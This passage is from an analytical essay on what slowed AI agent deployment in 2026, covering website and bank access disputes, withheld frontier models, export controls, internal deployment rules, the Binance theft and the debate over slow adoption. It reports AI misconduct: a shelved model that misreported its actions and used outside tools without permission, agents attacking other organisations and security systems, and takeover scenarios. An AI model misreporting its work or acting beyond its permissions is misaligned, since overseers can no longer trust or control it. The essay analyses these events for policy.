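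Amazon asked the appeals court to reconsider, and the court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. This latest ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to admit any agent. On 20 September Amazon began to block Meta's assistant Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) reports that a day later Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relied on contract law. It also accused Perplexity of giving the appeals court an account that the company's own servers contradicted. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) adds that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI as well.

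Amazon's reasons involve both security and control of its shop. It told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use a password without seeing it. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised pages, and argues that they should respect a seller's choice to stay out, just as food delivery apps should respect a restaurant's. It described agents as "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" in its request for reconsideration, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*.

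Perplexity replied that Amazon could not show any lost sales or dissatisfied customers from the eight months when Comet operated freely. PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban* also reports that Amazon could lose advertising revenue if customers stop looking at its pages, and that it has its own shopping assistant. The appeals judges found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and wrote that the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology". The Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief warning that a broad reading of the hacking laws could make it a crime for journalists and researchers to use automated tools on accounts that people voluntarily share with them.

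Amazon has a stronger case for asking agents to identify themselves than for claiming that they harm customers. A shop that can't tell an agent from a thief with a stolen password will find fraud harder to stop. But an agent that identifies itself is easy to block, so developers have little reason to be open about their agents until some websites agree to accept them. Identification would not settle everything either, because, as Blycha and colleagues point out, current technical standards can establish that an agent was authorised to act but not who is legally responsible for it.

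A business customer faces an added risk, because if it is considered the one accessing the website, it may also be the one breaking the site's terms. The furniture maker could lose its account with a timber supplier because its agent ignored a ban on automated ordering.

### Banks and outside agents

Banks have a similar dispute about who may act for a customer, though the public evidence concerns data aggregators more than AI agents. Aggregators, such as Plaid, connect bank accounts to budgeting and payment apps with the customer's consent. In a July 2025 memo, a JPMorgan employee complained that aggregators' requests were "massively taxing our systems", because they collected data several times a day even if the customer wasn't using the app (Advisor Perspectives, *In JPMorgan’s Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position*, 2025). The bank had told financial technology firms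 to pay for data they had typically received free (Bloomberg Government, *JPMorgan Tells Fintechs to Pay Up for Customer Data Access*). By September it had a deal with Plaid, which shows that a refusal can be the opening position in a negotiation over price.

Banks have more reason to be cautious about agents that can move money than about software that only reads balances. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and an agent that reads them may pay the attacker. American rules protect customers from most unauthorised transfers, but usually not from transfers made by someone the customer gave their password to. It is unclear how that exception applies to software, so a bank can't be sure who would bear the loss.

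Banks also have a commercial motive to keep agents out. Customers may open an AI agent instead of their bank's app, and a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warns that banks could lose their relationship with those customers.

Legislators can override these refusals. Since 2018, EU law has required banks to give licensed payment firms access to an account if its holder agrees. The American statute on financial data counts an "agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual as a consumer. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used that statute to require free data sharing, but banks sued, and a year later a court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule while the bureau reconsidered it. Licensing outside firms, as the EU does, seems a better way to deal with fraud than letting each bank decide which of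 its competitors to trust.

### How much of the delay comes from regulation?

Experts on a 2026 conference panel about agents in banking and insurance argued that only regulation prevents AI from becoming fully autonomous, according to Mahoning Matters' *JPMorgan executive says only regulation is keeping AI in check*. But AiNews reports that JPMorgan's analytics chief, Waldron, considers long-running agents unready for corporate use because of security concerns. If Waldron is right, removing the regulations would not be enough to get those agents deployed.

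Regulation is an even weaker explanation outside banking and medicine. No official has to approve an agent that matches invoices, writes software or pays small refunds, yet most organisations don't let agents do such work alone. The costs of errors and integration explain this better than regulation does.

Even in regulated fields, much of the work falls outside the rules. A law firm can have an agent research a case if a lawyer takes responsibility for what the firm files, and a hospital can have one draft letters for doctors to sign. People also get around bans. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the use of tools for evading the block rose after the data protection authority in Italy forced ChatGPT offline in the country in April 2023. Companies, which have more to lose than individuals, are less likely to take that risk.

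Rules can also help sales. IDx-DR got a billing code after the FDA authorised it. A hospital manager who can't test diagnostic software can also rely on the agency's review. If approval disappeared, some hospitals would adopt agents sooner, while others would wait for other assurance. The Sedasys case suggests that the terms of an approval can matter as much as getting one.

| Position in late 2026 | Uses of agents | What limits them |
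|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Starting a prescription without a clinician in the US | Drug and licensing law |
| Blocked | Selling AI therapy in Illinois | State ban |
| Blocked | Shopping on Amazon with Muse | The website's owner |
| Delayed | Renewing prescriptions in Utah | Doctors' review in the pilot's first phase |
| Delayed | Diagnosing disease without a clinician | FDA authorisation for each use |
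| Allowed with real supervision | Rejecting job or loan applicants in the EU | Data protection law, with AI Act duties from December 2027 |
| Untouched by special permission | Writing code, matching invoices, drafting documents for a professional to sign | Mainly cost and reliability |

Better models should make approval easier to get, but they don't give software a licence, and the EU's duties will apply to hiring agents however good they are. Competitors could refuse agents more often as the agents improve. A clumsy shopping agent does Amazon little harm, but one that customers trust to compare every shop could take away much of the attention that Amazon sells to advertisers.

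## Models held back by developers and governments

When a developer withholds a model, by choice or because a government requires it, no outside customer can use it. By contrast, an agent that Amazon keeps out of its own shop still works elsewhere. In 2026, several of the most capable models were withheld, mainly because they were unusually good at breaking into computers.

### Mythos Preview and its chosen partners

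Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the company said it withheld the model because AI models could now beat "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. It wanted the makers of important software to fix their products before attackers had anything similar.

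According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first users of Mythos included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage. 9to5Mac (2026) reports that Anthropic invited about 150 more in June, bringing the total to around 200, and that each newcomer had to meet its security requirements. Outsiders reportedly gained access to Mythos without permission. Each added partner also brings employees and contractors whose accounts someone could steal.

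The public got most of Mythos's abilities in June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos's successor, Mythos 5. Fable models have safeguards that block or limit their work in risky areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the latest Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

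On 12 June, less than two weeks after Fable 5 became public, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about access to its models. The letter required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access either model, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The government did not publish the letter, but Anthropic described it as an order that cited national security authorities, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

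Some "trusted" American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Four days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the export controls, after Anthropic had added more safeguards (Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after it was taken offline.

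The legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog suggests that export law applies only awkwardly to model access, and notes that the Trump administration had rescinded a rule that would have covered model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to S&P Global (2026), a Commerce official told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision and that none needed to. These doubts did not help customers, because Anthropic complied immediately.

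### GPT-5.6 and the argument over licensing

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but began with about 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The government's main worry was again cybersecurity. OpenAI thought the model was better at finding and repairing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks. It objected that such limits keep the best tools from people who defend computer systems, but accepted them as the quickest route to a general release. After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

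Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described the outcome as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of early access to powerful models and disclaims any licensing requirement.

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system exists anyway, because the administration now determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No statute gives it that power. On this view, OpenAI's consent meant little because it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning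 Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day OpenAI announced the limit.

The dispute depends on what would happen to a developer that refused a request. Neither case shows this, because Anthropic received an order and OpenAI agreed. Still, a company planning a release has good reason to act as if it needed permission. In one respect it is worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, which would normally specify what it must prove, how long the decision may take and where it can appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework for testing models in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) wrote in October, in *The Many Open Questions*, that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

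Conner accepts that a government may need to stop a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Conner objects that officials can favour friends and punish critics if they decide in secret and no court reviews their decisions. The administration had been fighting Anthropic over military contracts since February, so it is reasonable to suspect that the action was a punishment, though the dispute doesn't prove it.

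### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI delayed its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, without any public order from the government, and spent several weeks strengthening its safeguards before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, announced that the model was the first to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

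After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. These delays slowed OpenAI's own development, whereas most decisions to withhold a model affect only outsiders.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations first, with paying customers due to follow within days (Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI warned that the new safeguards might interrupt other users' legitimate work, including long-running tasks that have little to do with security. In ChatGPT, a user can review the action and continue, but a task running through a company's own software stops. A deployer could therefore find the public version less reliable than the model's abilities suggest.

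On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and it more often went ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI moved on to later models and was selling GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November.

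Both faults would have caused serious problems for deployers, because a clerk can't supervise an agent that misreports its actions, and an approval step is useless if the agent doesn't stop for it. A careful customer would therefore have had some of the same reasons to refuse the model that OpenAI had to shelve it, though customers never got to make that choice.

### Why a withheld model is still in use

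Developers normally use a new model internally before they release it. Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself stop employees from using the model. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the company wanted development to be safe for its own staff's use as well as for released products (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

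Employees often get a less restricted model than customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" versions, which developers train to comply with any request and use for research. An internal agent may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental software, start training runs and call on other AI systems. These permissions make it useful for building the next model, the work developers most want to automate, but they also make its mistakes potentially more harmful. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal was an internal agent.

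### How large the internal-public gap is

The internal-public gap is the difference in capability between the models a developer uses internally and those the public can use. Outsiders can't measure it directly because developers don't regularly publish results for unannounced models, but the 2026 cases allow rough estimates.

Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model by 24 February, six weeks before 7 April, and on 2 June the company was still only promising to release such models to all its customers. Staff therefore had access at least 14 weeks before the public did. On the faster reading of METR's data, the length of task that the best models can complete grows tenfold a year. At that rate, a 14-week lead means the internal model can handle tasks about 1.9 times as long as the best public one can (10^(14/52) ≈ 1.9). At METR's older rate, a doubling every seven months, the figure is about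 1.4. Mythos Preview may be an extreme case, though, since Anthropic held it back on purpose.

Benchmark results give another estimate of how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. If Anthropic used Fable 5.2 internally before releasing it, as developers usually do, its customers had access only to models such as Claude Opus 5.5 during that time. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test of paid remote work, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5. On a test of operating a computer, Fable 5.2 scored 89.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 87.2%. An unreleased model could thus be far ahead of the public ones at some kinds of work and only slightly ahead at others.

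Part of the gap remains after release, because safeguards restrict what the public version will do. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, the safeguards made almost no difference: Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic reports only the Mythos score. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all give only vetted users the versions that are most capable at cybersecurity. These restrictions barely affect a retailer that wants an agent to pay refunds.

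These estimates suggest a lead of weeks to months in 2026, but they leave out models that developers never announce and the greater permissions that internal agents have. Some people worry that even a short lead gives developers too much power, especially if they use it to build better models faster.

### What the law requires for internal use

Three sets of rules cover the internal use of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are nearly identical on this point. The third set is the EU's AI Act, together with a Code of Practice that developers can sign to show they comply.

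| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models |
| Plan for managing risk | Published, and must cover internal use | Published, and must cover internal use | Must cover the model's whole life, including development |
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | Detailed report due when a model goes on the market |
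| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Must report, even for unreleased models |

Both state laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people at imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company. California's law protects employees who work on these risks if they report problems. New York's law doesn't, but it requires large developers to register so that regulators know whom to ask.

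Kwon and Casper examined these laws as they stood in January 2026 and found three kinds of gap, one of which is unclear scope. Neither state defines "extensively", so a developer can treat a model that does much of the company's daily work as still being in research. The EU's AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service "for own use", which seems to include internal deployment, though no court has tested that reading. The Act exempts only systems built solely for scientific research. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would prohibit developers from deploying a model that breaks its rules, but it defines deployment as release outside the company.

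The rules also depend on a model staying roughly the same between assessments. A developer might assess an internal agent in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. By March the agent could be far more capable, but if the developer had judged each change minor, it would have no duty to report until the quarter ended.

Regulators also know too little to check what developers tell them. Products on sale draw complaints, news coverage and outside research that internal models don't. The state laws require developers to provide summaries, but not the test results behind them. Regulators can sometimes demand more, but only if they know that a model exists and that the law covers it, and they often can't know this without the information they would be demanding.

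Maheshwari and colleagues propose a common format that would satisfy all three sets of rules. Whenever a developer begins to use a substantially more capable or riskier model, it would write a report arguing that its internal use of the model is safe. Details about threats from its own staff would go only to regulators. Tying reports to model changes instead of fixed dates would fix the timing, but regulators would still rely on what the developer tells them.

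Kwon and Casper set out stronger options without choosing among them. Legal duties could begin when a company relies on a model for important work, whatever it calls that work. This rule would match the risk well but depend on honest reporting. Companies could instead have to report once they had used a set amount of computation to run a model. That would be easier to verify, but it could catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Regulators could also require continuous logs, inspect them, and see the full test results in confidence. Banking, nuclear and drug regulators already handle secret commercial information this way. Confidential access to test results would reveal more than the other options about the size of the gap between internal and public models. It would add little work for developers, since they run the tests anyway, but the regulator would have to protect the results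 from theft.

### One decision instead of thousands

Errors, insurance and integration cost some firms more than others, so firms can reach different decisions about whether to deploy the same agent. When a developer or a government withholds a model, those costs don't affect who can use it. Firms that used Fable 5 to draft emails lost access on the same day as firms that had rebuilt a department around it.

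A single decision can also reverse the barrier, which is why the delays in 2026 were short. GPT-5.6 was released 13 days late, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A company that needs a year to reorganise how it pays invoices would hardly be affected by such a delay before a release. A withdrawal would disrupt it much more, because its agent would stop working and its clerks might already have moved to other jobs. The June controls gave firms a reason to keep a second model ready, which adds to the cost of integration.

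Better models tend to weaken the other barriers to deployment, but they can give developers and governments more reason to hold them back. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra were restricted because they were so capable. Better safeguards make models easier to release. When OpenAI tested whether models would attack surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 tried in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That result helped OpenAI justify a release. But the next version regressed, so developers can't count on each new model being easier to release than the last.

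## Whether slow deployment limits dangerous use

Barriers that keep agents out of useful work can also prevent harm. If a hospital never allows an agent to set insulin doses, it can't give a patient a fatal dose. The argument that slow deployment makes AI less dangerous has four premises.

1. The harm that agents do grows with their number and with the powers people give them.
2. Friction holds back the dangerous uses, and not only the useful ones.
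3. People use the time gained to prepare.
4. The delay does not end in a sudden jump.

Narayanan and Kapoor make the strongest case that slow deployment limits dangerous use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that the risks of AI, like its benefits, come mainly from deploying it, not from developing it. They also think that safety concerns already slow deployment in high-stakes work. In earlier research, they listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most used decades-old statistical methods.

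According to the essay, agents gain authority in steps. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips quickly, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. Small failures also teach regulators what to fix. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers to curb trading. The essay leaves out military AI, where these checks may be weaker.

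### Permissions and the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves began taking about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) traces the attack to June. While trying to install an AI coding tool, an employee who worked on the exchange's wallets, which hold its funds, clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded tampered software. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who worked on the wallet team. In September another engineer downloaded malicious code as part of a fake job interview.

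On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). The theft lasted nearly four hours. The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.

Ori Segal, who runs a security company, considers the use of the victim's AI the only new element of the Binance hack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the others, including a fake recruiter, reused passwords and an overly broad permission, and adds that "none of it required a model".

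The theft supports the first premise, because the attackers could not have hijacked a tool that Binance had never deployed. It is unclear whether they could have reached the two machines without the tool. The case also suggests that what agents can do matters more than how many there are, since one agent that can reach the computers of people who control billions of dollars is more useful to a thief than a thousand that can only draft emails.

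Some agents prevent harm, so having more agents doesn't always increase it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If barriers to deployment had kept Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, they would have helped the attackers.

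### A hospital and a ransomware crew

The barriers that slow a hospital's use of agents hardly affect a ransomware crew, which locks an organisation's files and demands payment to release them.

| Friction | Hospital | Ransomware crew |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of errors | A wrong dose can kill a patient | Most failed attempts cost almost nothing |
| Liability | Patients can sue | The crew is already breaking the law |
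| Insurance | An exclusion may leave it without cover | It needs none |
| Integration | Old record systems, and several departments to persuade | Its own computers, and few people to persuade |
| Permission | Regulators, professions and privacy law | It asks nobody |

The reliability threshold, 1 − r/L, can be very low for criminal work. Suppose a criminal uses an agent to send phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords. If a failed email costs one cent and checking it first would cost $5, the threshold is far below zero, so the criminal can send every email unchecked even if nearly all of them fail.

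Patient attackers have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. If one mistake would alert the target and waste $1 million of preparation, the reliability threshold for using an agent rises to 99.9995%. The Binance thieves prepared for months, and an unreliable agent might have exposed them. The risk of errors therefore restrains some of the most ambitious criminals, at least until agents improve.

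Slow deployment has not entirely kept malicious groups from using AI. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident database, describes groups linked to North Korea using AI by April 2026 to create deepfakes, deceive employees and find software flaws. At that time, no American hospital could lawfully let an AI agent start a prescription without a clinician.

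Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on friction to stop criminals either. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so they expect safeguards inside models to fail against determined attackers. They want the main defences, such as email filters, safer browsers and trained staff, to be where attacks arrive. Their reassurance about misuse depends on those defences working, so it differs from their argument about accidents.

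### How far open-weight models lag

Limited access to the best models hinders criminals more than slow deployment does. A developer can monitor and ban users of a closed model, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights. Anyone can then remove the safeguards and run the model privately.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days ago a public closed model first reached the current best open-weight score on an index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had reached the level of Claude Fable 5.1, with a lag of 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. In May, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January, using its own index.

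For dangerous use, the lag in cyber abilities matters more. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June (AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)).

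Open models may trail closed ones by more than the 93 days Raschka counted. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions are harder to train for. Raschka's count also starts when a closed model becomes public, so it leaves out any time the developer's staff had the model before then. Adding a head start like the 14 weeks that Anthropic's staff had with a Mythos-class model would roughly double the 93 days.

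Attackers don't need much money to use AI agents. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. A full-length attempt cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a real company with good security would be harder to attack.

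### What defenders do with the time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argued in 2025 that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, but that they can use that time to prepare.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this preparation adaptation, which it defines as reducing the harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. It divides adaptation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying its effects. In the hospital's case, prosecutions may deter some ransomware crews, up-to-date software blocks others, and offline backups limit the damage from those that get in.

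A head start helps only if defenders install fixes before attackers catch up. Suppose criminals get a new hacking ability six months after software makers do. A maker spends three months finding and fixing the flaws, and a hospital installs the fix a month later, two months before the attacks begin. A second hospital takes seven months to install it because the suppliers of its scanners must approve the update first, so it is exposed for four months (3 + 7 − 6). If legal or budget worries also delay the maker's use of AI by four months, the first hospital is exposed too, for two months.

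The second hospital has real precedents. In March 2017, Microsoft issued a free fix for a flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited two months later. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and that every infected organisation had been running unpatched or unsupported software.

AI can also shorten the time defenders have to get a fix to users, because it can help attackers use the published fix to find and exploit the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks from browser fixes that developers had published but users had not yet received.

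Software makers used some of the time they gained in 2026, when selected companies got Mythos Preview before anyone else. October brought a flood of disclosures of critical flaws, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, describes an industry working on a huge backlog of repairs.

Lambert argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of disaster. A few weeks later, after the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was more nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the right word.

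The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos had leaked in April. By the time criminals could download GLM-5.3, defenders had spent months using Mythos to find software flaws. An April leak would have given attackers and defenders the model at the same time. The calm could therefore mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the defenders' head start worked, and nobody has yet determined which.

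Institutions that deal with accidents have been slower than software makers, and they have not always prepared in the time they had. The EU, for example, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI because the standards were late.

### Whether unused capability builds up

Models keep improving while their deployment is restricted. If a state banned agents from some kind of medical work for three years, the length of task that agents can complete would grow about 35-fold during the ban at METR's older rate of progress, and 1,000-fold at the faster estimate. When the ban ended, clinics could go straight from using no agent to using one much more powerful than any they had learned to supervise. They would have some experience to draw on, because the same models would have been doing other work in the meantime.

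How many organisations drop human approval at once depends on what they were waiting for. For example, 1,000 firms might have agents that prepare payments for a clerk to approve. If each firm drops the approval when errors become rare enough for its own business, and the acceptable rates range from 2% down to 0.01%, the last firm will follow the first by roughly two to five years, assuming errors fall tenfold every one to two years. But if all the firms are waiting for the same insurer to change its policy, they could drop the approvals in the same month.

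The use of agents' capabilities may be most likely to jump when firms drop approval steps. Firms that supervise their agents have already connected them to their systems, so letting them act alone may require little more than changing a setting. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves predict that approving every action will usually either become a formality or lose out to a less safe alternative. They expect firms to replace it with other controls, such as audits, automatic monitoring and limits on what an agent can access. If competition pushes firms to drop approvals before those controls are ready, they could quickly start using capabilities that had built up over years.

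Earlier technologies offer little evidence that use would jump overnight. The surge in American manufacturing productivity after electrification lasted a decade, and Waymo took 21 months to increase its weekly rides eightfold. But manufacturers had to rebuild their factories and Waymo had to buy cars, while a software update can reach every customer in a day.

Access to AI can change faster than its use. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that try to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because a single leak of a model's weights could defeat those policies. Even if open-weight models stay a steady interval behind the leading models, criminals get access to sudden advances after that interval. AISI counted the progress made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 among the largest jumps in cyber capability it had measured. Open-weight models had matched much of that progress by the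 end of the year.

Agent use still seems unlikely to jump across the whole economy at once, since firms are waiting for different things. A jump within a particular occupation is more plausible, especially where a single law, insurer or website is the last obstacle.

### The dispute over "AI as Normal Technology"

Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that slow adoption is very reassuring. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, accepts that diffusion may be slow but argues that this reflects institutions rather than AI itself. A change can take decades and still be unprecedented. The reply also compares AI to smartphones and social media, which spread in years, rather than to electricity.

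In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that AI's effects on society depend more on deployment than on capability. They see little middle ground between their view and that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon escapes human control, because the two sides disagree about how technology causes social change. Their original essay also called electricity and the internet "normal", so the word does not imply that AI will change little.

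The critic's point about institutions only partly works as a claim about risk. While an agent stays out of a hospital, patients there are safe from its mistakes, whether the reason is the hospital's caution or the technology's limits. The point is a stronger objection to the idea that the delay will end gradually, because institutions can change their minds quickly and low adoption today doesn't show how capable the undeployed agents are.

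The two sides also disagree about whether human supervision will stay useful. According to the 2026 reply, teams of a person and a computer once seemed to play better chess than a computer alone, but by about 2013 the person added nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as an exception where speed matters, and think people are already close to the limit at tasks such as forecasting elections. The reply's counterexample is protein structure prediction, where speed was not the obstacle and AI became far more accurate than people. This is a good reason not to assume that people are near the limit at other tasks. If human review stops catching errors in many jobs, firms will lose their main reason to pay for it, and one of the most common frictions slowing deployment will disappear.

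### Accidents, misuse and misaligned systems

The obstacles that slow deployment work best against accidents. A hospital that would have to pay for a fatal dose has reason not to let an agent set insulin doses, and such reasons are strongest where a mistake would do the most harm. The protection is weaker when people outside the organization bear the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor point to the early steamboat, mining and meatpacking industries, where companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them pay for the consequences.

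Ordinary friction in deployment may do more harm than good against misuse, because it slows hospitals' defences without slowing ransomware crews. The lag of open-weight models behind the best models does help, provided that defenders get the better models first and can install the defences they build. A few months may be enough to fix security flaws in a browser, but it is much too short to prepare for a new biological weapon, for which a country might need vaccines as well as the checks on dangerous materials that Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

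A misaligned system, one that acts against its developer's intentions, can do damage before any customer can refuse it. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of step-by-step trust assumes that an agent proves itself in minor work before it gets more power. But developers often give new models broad permissions inside the company first. In a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team in November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a secret, runaway acceleration of AI research would be bad and that governments should watch for it. Caution among customers such as hospitals would not slow such an acceleration.

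## Whether slow deployment leaves the risk with fewer or less careful actors

If a hospital refuses to buy an agent, the developer can still use a stronger one internally, and a less cautious clinic can still buy the agent the hospital turned down. Critics of slow deployment base two objections on these facts. The first is that if strong models reach the public late or never, only a few developers and officials will have the power that comes with using them. The second is that if barriers deter careful firms sooner than careless ones, the agents still in use will be run by less careful firms.

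The objection about power applies mainly to models that developers or governments withhold, while the objection about selection applies mainly to agents that anyone can buy. One objection could be right even if the other is wrong.

### The argument against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, a mid-2026 post on the blog AI Futures Notes, is about the worst outcomes, in which a misaligned AI, or a small group of people using AI, takes control of society. It describes development as a loop in which a company uses a new model internally to help build a more capable successor, then releases the successor. If the successor has both the ability and the desire to take over, it does. If not, the company uses it internally and the loop repeats.

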